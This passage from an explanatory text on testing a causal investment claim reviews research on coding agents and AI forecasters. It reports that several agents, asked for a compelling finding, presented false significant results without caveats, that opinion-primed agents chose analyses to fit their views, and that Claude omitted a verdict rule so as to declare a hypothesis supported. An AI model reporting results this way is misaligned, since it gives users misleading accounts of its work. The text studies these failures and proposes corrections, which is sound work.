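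An investor who skips this planning can tell an agent to find the best evidence. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured how often agents given such a request find effects in data that contain none.

The researchers simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme that helps people into work. Each trial had 2,000 participants across four sites, and a randomly chosen half at each site joined the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They invited the agent to explore outcomes, dates and groups of participants, and asked it to discuss the alternatives it had considered.

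| Agent | Headline finding was significant | Of these, opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, opening said that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% |

All of these findings were false. The last two columns describe the first 800 characters of each report, because how a report opens makes a large difference to what a reader would believe. Opus reported a significant finding in 52 of 97 usable reports, but more than half of those 52 opened by saying that the finding did not hold up, for example after a correction for multiple tests. About 18 of Opus's 97 reports opened with a significant finding and no concrete reason to doubt it, compared with about 82 of 99 for Luna.

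The agents were arguably just following the prompt, but it contained no instruction to ignore chance, and investors and managers do ask for compelling findings. The result also appeared outside simulated data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published economics studies and added treatments that could not have had any effect, either by shuffling who had received the real treatment or by inventing one. Luna reported a significant result in 97% of 102 such datasets.

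The agents' calculations were mostly sound. When the researchers took programs that Luna had written in a related simulation and ran them on new data with no effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about the 5% expected by chance. The false positives came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data, so testing on held-back data would have exposed most of them.

### Replaying the search

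Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a way to correct a p-value after an agent has searched. It relies on the agent being able to start again with no memory of its first attempt, which a human analyst cannot do.

The agent first analyses the full data and saves its analysis as a program. The researchers then draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the program on each. They sort the samples into favourable ones, where the program gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and unfavourable ones. They give a fresh agent the original prompt with one of these samples, record whether it chooses the same analysis, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on both kinds of sample, the results did not influence its choice and the researchers can accept the p-value.

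If it chooses the analysis more often on favourable samples, the p-value needs to go up:

corrected p = p × λ

The selection multiplier λ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least this low, divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis at all. This is Bayes' rule again. Without an effect, a p-value of p or lower turns up with probability p, and multiplying by λ gives its probability among the cases where the agent chose that analysis. If a₁ is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable samples and a₀ the rate on unfavourable ones, the formula becomes:

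corrected p = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

The researchers tried this on Card and Krueger's restaurant data. They asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. Luna reported that the wage rise had added about 3 jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. In the replays, Luna chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable samples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%).

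If the wage rise had no effect, this analysis would give a p-value of 0.0252 or lower in 252 of 10,000 data sets. Luna would choose the analysis in about 32 of those 252 and in about 701 of the other 9,748. So Luna would report it about 733 times, and about 32 of those reports, or 4.3%, would have a p-value that low. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.043, which is the original multiplied by 1.72. The result is still just significant, but the number of replays leaves some uncertainty, and the upper bound of 0.052 is not significant.

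Searching for one compelling finding in the simulated trials distorted the p-values far more. The median multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.002 into 0.038. With 640 replays for each analysis, the correction reduced Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But it also missed more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a fixed test detected this in 79% of datasets, while the corrected test, using 240 replays, found a significant effect in 49%.

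The method depends on several assumptions that the investor would have to check:

- The prompt must not depend on the data. An investor who reads the first answer and asks the agent to try again has joined the search, and nobody can replay the investor.
- The companies must be independent of one another, or the samples must keep related ones together. Retailers that share a wholesaler may not be independent.
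- The chosen test must be valid when nobody searches, and the agent must run it correctly and describe it accurately. *Fisher-R1* (2026) found that agents can make subtle errors even on well-defined tests.
- The agent must react to results in much the same way on small samples as on the full data.
- The agent must choose the same analysis often enough to measure. In the simulated trials, 19 of Luna's 99 analyses never came up again in any replay, so the researchers treated them as not significant.

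Nor does the correction remove confounding by weak demand.

Many agents try to correct for their own searches, but they do so unreliably. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 analyses it had run and applied a correction that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replaying the search gave 0.053. In 200 runs on shuffled data, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. Such a count omits analyses that the agent would have run on different data, but it can also overcorrect by including analyses that hardly affected the agent's choice.

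An agent's caution on one task also does not reliably predict its caution on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always refused to lead with the most compelling result on the restaurant data, where its multiplier was 1.00, but it reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. It may have recognised the restaurant data, since it named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its sessions, but disguising the data made almost no difference to the multiplier.

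### Agents with opinions

The agents in those experiments had no reason to prefer a particular result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs to see whether they would reach opposing conclusions from the same data. One of the study's four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Some agents read a short paragraph describing them as favouring immigration, and others read one describing them as opposing it. All of them then received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously.

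Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report. Agents that favoured immigration tended to report that it raised support for welfare, and agents that opposed it tended to report the reverse. The gap between the two groups was 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with support for welfare.

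Both groups began with nearly identical results, then diverged. When a simple analysis linked immigration to lower support, an agent opposed to immigration took this as evidence. An agent in favour of immigration, with a similar result, treated it as possibly confounded by differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either response can be good practice. The bias came from raising the objection only when the result was unwelcome, and then choosing from the 100 a result that fit the agent's view.

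Reviewers could rarely see this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports across the four questions (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%). They saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 the agent left out. The human reviewers also agreed only modestly with one another, so a pass was not a demanding standard.

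Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result with those of other sound analyses that agents produce from the same data. Their m-value is twice the share of those analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction, so a low value means the result is unusual. The m-value depends on which opinions the agents are given, and a biased search can still produce an ordinary result. Gunsilius and colleagues found one such result with an m-value of 0.23, well within the normal range. Luna had chosen it 2.4 times as often when the evidence looked at least as strong. Luna had labeled its search a "breadth check" and then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

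The effect of opinions may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found a similar result with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the same question. An opinion against immigration changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions.

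A direct instruction had more effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its reports, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. Claude did this by omitting the rule that was supposed to turn the estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. The investor should therefore write down such a rule in advance and apply it to the agent's numbers, whatever the agent concludes.

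### Agents that drop a claim, and agents that attack one

Agents do not always hold on to an attractive result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Both agents started with marketable claims but dropped them for negative results when their experiments failed. A review of the agents' code and logs found no experiments hidden or misrepresented to tell a better story. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction, 7 had expected the agents to search for significance or pick favourable results.

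This is encouraging, but the negative results were poorly supported. The agents abandoned their best ideas within hours, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. One agent tried six approaches to a problem, rejected them all within 14 hours and then argued that no such method could work. The original authors rejected both papers. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions also ended in an honest negative finding, but its experiments were too small.

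The agents worked on only two questions, and they were asked to write a paper that would satisfy expert reviewers rather than to produce one compelling finding. Failing to find a link in a small test is weak evidence against it. If the investor ran the test of the payment law on 40 retailers and found nothing, the probability that the late-payment claim is true would fall only from 8.5% to 7.6%.

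Fa and Culjak propose that agents try to refute claims. Under their standard, a result from an agent's analysis of existing data is incomplete until the agent has tried its best to refute it, by looking for confounders, selection effects and choices that the result depends on. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took time, but with agents they take much less.

POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, already does part of this. It designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and runs them on existing databases. It converts each result to an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One common conversion from a p-value is 1/(2√p), so 0.01 becomes 5 and 0.04 becomes 2.5. POPPER multiplies the e-values as it goes. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many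 tests POPPER runs, provided each test is valid given the earlier ones. Two tests with those p-values give 12.5, which is below that threshold. POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctoral-level training and took much less time. However, it cannot run physical experiments, so it can still mistake an association for a cause.

An agent told to refute a claim can also search too hard. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and it did, with a p-value of 0.0006. The other, told to find no relationship, reported a p-value of 0.855. Both used defensible methods. A refutation found by trying many analyses deserves as much suspicion as a discovery made the same way, so the investor should fix the refuting tests in advance too.

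### What the test is worth to the investor

Suppose the investor gives an agent the accounts of several hundred retailers and asks for compelling evidence that late payment lowers sales. Suppose also that the agent would find a significant result for 95% of true claims and for 54% of false ones, as Opus did in the simulated trials. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, so a significant result would raise the probability that the claim is true from 8.5% to 14%.

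The 54% comes from a different task, so it may be too high or too low for this one. An agent testing one claim has fewer outcomes to choose from than an agent that may report anything, which should lower the rate. But weak demand can produce the pattern in the accounts without any luck, which would raise it.

The investor instead uses the payment law. Before buying any figures, they write down the two groups of 310 retailers, the sales measure, the dates and the three checks, and an agent turns this plan into a program. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, so its likelihood ratio is 16. Of the 1,000 original proposals, about 22 real and 233 false ones had passed the earlier checks. A test like this would pass about 17 of those real proposals and 12 of the false ones.

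The program finds a significant rise in sales at the retailers that had to pay sooner, and the probability that late payment lowers sales goes from 8.5% to about 60%. If it had found no significant rise, the probability would have dropped to about 2%.

The 5% covers only false claims that pass by chance. If large and small retailers might have diverged for some other reason, so that false claims would pass 15% of the time, the same result would raise the investor's confidence in the claim only to 33%. The three checks matter because they test for such reasons. In the example, larger retailers had not been growing faster before the law, those that had always paid promptly did not pull ahead, and income from repairs did not rise, so the investor stays at 60%.

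## Scoring proposed links as forecasts

The payment law gave the investor evidence about past sales. To give an edge, the link also has to help forecast sales that nobody knows yet. The investor could also use a record of these forecasts to judge whether the model's other proposals deserve attention.

### Three forecasts and their score

Nobody can score the claim "late payment lowers sales", because it has no date and no measure. A forecast needs a probability, a deadline, an event that will clearly either happen or not, and a source that will show whether it did. In December 2026, the investor writes three forecasts about sales in 2027. The retailers' accounts will show by June 2028 whether each predicted event happened.

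One of the forecasts assumes that the law changes again in January 2027, extending the 30-day rule to retailers with 100 to 249 employees. The investor can then compare 80 slow payers just above the new limit with 80 just below it. On the earlier assumptions (a true effect of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10), the newly covered group would grow faster about 90% of the time if late payment lowers sales, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The investor gives the claim a 60% chance, so the forecast that the newly covered group will grow faster should be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%.

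The table shows how the three forecasts might turn out.

| Forecast for 2027 | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payers on the list grow more slowly than prompt payers | 80% | Yes | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| A named chain that has just begun to pay late sells less than in 2026 | 70% | No | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Retailers newly covered by the law grow faster than exempt ones | 74% | Yes | (0.74 − 1)² = 0.07 |

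The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps, here 0.60/3, or 0.20. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 (Lu, 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*). The investor did slightly better than someone who always answers 50%.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p, so exaggeration makes the expected score worse. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. It is 0.25 for a 50% event and 0.09 for a 90% event, so a low score on easy questions may reflect less skill than a higher score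 on hard ones.

### What a correct forecast supports

Two of the three forecasts came true, but only the one about the law gives much evidence about the cause. Weak demand would explain the first success, and the pattern in the old accounts, just as well as late payment would. The law, by contrast, made retailers change when they paid. The success of that forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability that late payment lowers sales from 60% to 73%. Failure would have lowered it to 23%.

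Some prediction markets, where people bet on future events, use conditional questions to investigate causes, such as "If this chain starts paying within 30 days, will its sales rise?" The market refunds all bets if the chain doesn't start paying within 30 days. But a chain that chooses to pay sooner may have the cash because its sales are already recovering, so "yes" could be the right answer even if prompt payment has no effect on sales. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that no rules for such a market can express the causal claim people usually intend. It suggests asking an AI forecaster for the probability that the causal claim is true, though nobody could then grade the answer.

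Accuracy also doesn't imply an edge over other forecasters. Suppose that analysts who had never heard of the late-payment claim would have given the three forecasts probabilities of 75%, 50% and 50%. Their Brier score would be 0.19, slightly better than the investor's 0.20, so the investor was moderately accurate but had no edge over them. The investor did better than the analysts on the law, but lost more on the named chain, and hardly differed from them on the first forecast because they already knew which retailers were struggling.

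### Parity with superforecasters

AI systems have become very accurate forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark collects probabilities for events before they happen and compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy.

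Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

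The p-value for the null hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate was 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore can't rule out equal accuracy, but this doesn't show that the systems match the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

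Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, expands on that last point in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also doubts that the market questions test much judgement, since some ask, for example, whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. It adds that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly reuse market prices.

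The old baseline also makes the leaderboard hard to read. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although none of their forecasts had changed. The question pool had become harder, which altered the scale. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

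A live comparison at the forecasting site Metaculus answers part of the objection. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as competing bots, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the summer round, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

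That makes parity more believable, at least for questions that resolve within a few months. It has also convinced some doubters, including De Neufville (2026), who had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he now considers them close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. But parity in accuracy doesn't show whether the systems' forecasts contain any information that a market price doesn't already reflect.

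### Information beyond the market price

A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. For its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Anyone can copy that price, and GPT-4.5 came close to doing so. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, according to an earlier finding by the institute that Good Judgment cites.

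Models can score much better by copying the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that they typically scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made the forecasts slightly worse.

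Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tried to measure what models add. Its authors build forecasting systems themselves and declare no other competing interest. They first fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then a second one that uses both the price and the forecaster's probability. The measure is the average gain in log-likelihood:

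information added = average of ln(probability from price and forecast) − ln(probability from price alone)

The gain on a question compares the probability that the price and forecast together gave to the actual outcome with the probability that the price alone gave it. For example, if an event happens after the price alone gave it 70% and the two together gave it 77%, the gain is ln(0.77/0.70), or about 0.095 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A forecaster who copies the price has zero gain, even if their Brier score is good.

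Adding any second predictor improves the fit slightly by luck, on average by 1/(2N) for N questions. With 50 questions that is 0.01 nats, which could be mistaken for knowledge, so Vaticinus Research subtracts it. Its analysis covers 370,972 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. After the correction, the models added about 0.001 nats, raising the probability of what happened by about 0.1%. From GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations, newer models added no more than older ones.

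Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or nearly 10%, in the only round with published human forecasts. That figure is based on 23 people and 56 questions. When Vaticinus Research compared people and models on the same questions, the gap was 0.087 nats, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true difference could be very small or about twice the estimate.

The ten-day-old market price may also make the superforecasters look better than they were. On the 56 questions, Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131. Dominus, who uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, gives it 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. If the older price explains the difference, some of the superforecasters' extra information was news that had reached the market by the time they answered.

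The "copier line" analysis by Dominus is somewhat more favorable to the best AI systems. It compares each forecaster's Brier score with that of the more recent price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Two came close: Cassi's system, which beat the price by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median, which beat it by 0.017. Neither interval includes zero before the correction. Other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests, so the uncorrected results deserve some weight. But Cassi's system may have looked up live prices, and its exact method is unknown.

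These analyses measure slightly different things. Vaticinus Research averages over hundreds of configurations of general models, many without news or search, so one excellent system would hardly affect the result. Systems from outside teams, which did their own research, added about 0.004 nats, but that advantage nearly disappeared when their best round was excluded. Beating the market price is also a stricter test than adding information to it, because a forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that improves the price.

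Two other projects look for such contributions. As Vaticinus Research describes it, Prophet Arena scores a model's advantage over the market and gives less weight to questions the market has already settled. The AIA Forecaster's developers, by its account, value a model for what it adds when combined with the market. Vaticinus Research says its results don't refute either approach. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers also tested it on 64 live markets and conceded that these were too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

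A forecaster can be accurate without having an edge over the market. In a *Financial Times* test described by Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market in forecasting US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Such a system could be useful to somebody who doesn't follow markets, but a trader wouldn't make money from it.

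Trading profits would be better evidence of an edge. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is the founder's own account, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to tell anyone. If true, it could still be consistent with the finding that forecasts add almost no information beyond the price, because that finding concerns liquid markets, where many people trade, while a bot can search hundreds of neglected markets for mistakes. Shares of large listed retailers trade in markets more like the liquid ones, so the investor should expect little edge from using a general model on them.

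### What makes forecasts worse

Some requests that seem helpful make forecasts less accurate. For example, a user who liked the story about suppliers might ask a model to imagine next year's retail news. Lu tested this kind of request by asking twelve models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discussed an event after it had happened. Eleven of the twelve forecast worse than when Lu asked them directly, even though they had the same news articles. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. These models are now old. The script also had to present the forecasters as never wrong, so the demand for certainty may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

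More information can also make a model's forecasts worse. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts. One model correctly answered that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. In another case, a model read reports of record highs and wrongly predicted that a share index would keep climbing. News still improved all four models' accuracy on finance questions. But each subject had only 25 questions, so even GPT-4.1's rise from 40% to 68% means seven more correct answers. The investor should keep news in the prompt but ask the model separately what has happened and what people merely expect.

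More capable models can make larger mistakes when something is growing fast. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the start of 50 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and asked for a range of future values. Cases rose exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. More capable models tended to forecast worse (correlation −0.62) because they recognised the exponential growth and extended it too far. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61).

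The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Telling models what the numbers represented helped with some subjects but not with hyperinflation.

A yes-or-no score can hide such errors. If the question is whether a price index will pass 100, forecasts of 200 and 2 billion both amount to a confident yes and get the same Brier score. Merrill and colleagues found that in their simulated world, stronger models looked better on yes-or-no questions but worse when they had to give a range of values. So the investor should also ask for a range that should contain the change in sales 80% of the time.

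Asking a model to reason like a Bayesian can make its forecasts worse. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a "Bayesian Reasoning" prompt worsened Brier scores by 0.03, a highly significant difference. A prompt to start from the base rate improved them by 0.011, but that was not significant. *AI forecasting in 2026* also reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did poorly in both of Metaculus' experiments, though the samples were small.

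This finding is about prompts and doesn't make Bayes' rule wrong. One possible explanation is that models invent likelihood ratios and multiply them as if the evidence were independent, which is the same mistake as treating seven overlapping checks as seven independent ones. It is safer to ask for a base rate and a final probability, and to multiply only likelihood ratios that have some basis.

### Backtests that leak the answer

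Instead of waiting until 2028 for a score, the investor could run a backtest, giving the model only the information available at some earlier date and asking it to forecast events that have since happened. For example, the investor could supply accounts for 2023 and ask which retailers' sales would fall in 2024. But the model's training data may include the answer.

Telling a model to forget what it learned from after a chosen date doesn't help much because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably separate that knowledge from the rest. Search tools can also reveal later information. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6", restricted the results to before 2020, and found pages about American politics near the top. The date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol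 in 2021, so the search engine was using later information to rank earlier pages. Other pages had wrong dates or contained later updates.

Even the choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a model on an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. A model that knows the current year can infer this. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred from the dates in this way. The investor's list could also leak answers if it leaves out retailers that have since gone bankrupt.

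A slight memory of the outcome distorts the score more than one might expect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, represent a leak as a pull towards the right answer:

reported forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 for no leak to 1 for complete recall. A leak reduces the forecast's error to 1 − w times what it would have been without the leak, and the Brier score squares that error. Suppose a model without a leak would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. A leak with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and the score to 0.09. That improvement of 0.27 is three quarters of what full recall would give.

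Researchers often look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff, the date when its training data end, than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can raise false alarms. They tested five leading models only on events after each model's cutoff, which the model could not have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Models know more about the world close to their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for later events even without a leak.

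Zhang and Stadie recommend two better comparisons. One looks for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, because useful background knowledge fades gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. The other checks whether accuracy changes by the same amount in a second model whose training ended before the test period. With such methods, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had failed the simpler check. Backtests can therefore be informative, but an investor with one model and forty retailers can't make either comparison reliably. Forecasts that the investor dates and saves before the event don't need these comparisons, provided the model can't see the result.

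### How long a record has to be

A live record avoids leaks but takes a long time to build. To test whether the model's forecasts beat the free ones, the investor takes the difference between the two squared gaps for each question. For the three retail forecasts, those differences were 0.02 and 0.18 in the investor's favour and 0.24 against, which is far more variation than any edge the investor could reasonably hope for.

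The number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

where d is the true average advantage and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. For an advantage of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, n is 7.84 × 225, or about 1,760. An investor who settled fifty forecasts a year would need 35 years.

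The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, and the number of questions needed depends heavily on it. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065, probably because their median forecast was seldom far from the market price. At that figure, 330 questions would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.01. Even with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 70 questions would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.05, but few forecasters beat a good market price by that much.

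The questions also have to be independent. Forecasts about forty retailers in one year are not, because a recession or a warm winter would affect most of them together. If the differences have a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, forty of them contain about as much information as eight independent ones (40/(1 + 39 × 0.1)). Spreading the forecasts over several years and industries would help more than adding another forty retailers.

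Even contests involving professional forecasters have few questions by this standard. Metaculus' spring comparison had 99 shared questions, and its confidence interval ran from bots trailing by 4.87 points to bots leading by 2.37. Lu cites a calculation in which, over 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain random errors beats one who knows every true probability 24% of the time.

A few striking hits therefore prove very little about a model, especially when people choose which ones to mention. If 1,000 users each test three worthless predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true, about 125 users will see all three succeed. Some of them will recommend the model to friends, while the other 875 are less likely to mention it. The investor should save every forecast when the model makes it, including the dull ones, and count them all.

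One well-designed forecast can still help test a single claim, as the forecast about the payment law does. But its result won't be known until 2028, so the investor still gives the late-payment claim a 60% chance.

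## Deciding whether to act on a link that remains uncertain

At 60%, the late-payment claim could easily be false, but the investor doesn't have to be sure of it before acting. Whether acting would pay on average depends on what the investor stands to gain and lose.

Suppose the investor is thinking of buying shares in slow-paying retailers that the extended law will soon force to pay on time. If late payment really lowers sales, the purchase should gain 100 units (thousands of dollars, say). If it doesn't, the investor should lose 40. Write p for the probability that the link is real, G for the gain and L for the loss. The average result of acting is

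p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when

p > L / (G + L)

With these figures the threshold is 40/140, or 29%.

| Evidence so far | Probability | Average result of buying |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation and seven passed checks | 8.5% | −28 |
| The same, plus a significant result from an agent asked for compelling evidence | 14% | −20 |
| The same checks, plus the test of the payment law planned in advance | 60% | +44 |

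The investor should therefore buy at 60% but not at 14%, although both figures come from a statistically significant result. Even at 33%, the estimate that accounts for other differences between large and small retailers, buying would gain about 6 units on average.

The estimated gain needs as much scrutiny as the probability. If other investors have already bought these shares for the same reason, the remaining gain might be only 20 units. The threshold would then be 67%, and the investor should stay out even at a probability of 60%. Halving the stake would halve both the gain and the loss, so it wouldn't change the threshold. But an investor who can't afford to lose 40 units should count the loss as larger than 40, which raises the threshold.

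The probability also has to apply to the claim that the action depends on. This purchase pays off only if faster payment raises sales, so it isn't enough for late payment to be a reliable warning sign.

### When a test is worth paying for

At 8.5%, buying without a test loses money on average, while doing nothing gains nothing. The investor can also test the claim and buy only if it passes. The planned test passes 80% of real links and 5% of false ones, so the chance that the claim is real and passes is 6.8% (0.085 × 0.8), and the chance that it is false and passes is 4.6% (0.915 × 0.05). Buying gains 100 units if the claim is real and loses 40 if it is false, so testing first gains about 5 units on average (0.068 × 100 − 0.046 × 40). The investor should therefore pay up to about 5 units for the test, including the value of their own time.

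Even a perfect test would be worth only 8.5 units, because the claim is real 8.5% of the time and investing then gains 100 units. Asking an agent for compelling evidence is worth nothing, because a significant result would raise the probability only to 14%. That is below the threshold, so the investor would stay out whatever the agent found.

The investor can use the same calculation to decide whether to wait. By June 2028, it will be clear whether the retailers newly covered by the law grew faster than the exempt ones. There is a 26% chance they didn't, which would lower the probability of the claim to 23%, and the investor wouldn't buy. Being able to avoid the purchase in that case is worth only about 2 units. Buying now is worth 44 units on average, and if the claim is true, the shares will probably have risen by 2028, so the investor shouldn't wait.

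### Dismissing a real link

Strict standards also discard real links. Of the 30 real links among the 1,000 original proposals, about 3 would come with an unconvincing explanation, about 5 would fail one of the seven checks, and the planned test would miss about 4. The investor would still find about 17, while someone who dismissed every claim below 29% without testing it would find none.

Some of these losses are worth accepting. A claim that fails one of the checks has about a 1.5% chance of being true, and passing the planned test would raise that to only 20%. The investor can drop such a claim without paying for the test, though it may still be true and is worth revisiting if better evidence turns up.

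Don Swanson's best-known discovery would have been easy to dismiss. In 1986, he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold because small blood vessels narrow too much. He found the link in other people's publications, and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out that he was a mathematician and information scientist rather than a physician.

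Swanson worked by hand from the titles of papers, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. *EpiphaNet* describes his steps. A few papers reported that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then looked through research on those properties for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. The two sets of papers didn't overlap, and researchers in one field didn't know about the other. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

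Other researchers had already measured the steps in Swanson's chain, whereas nobody has measured whether these retailers' suppliers held back stock.

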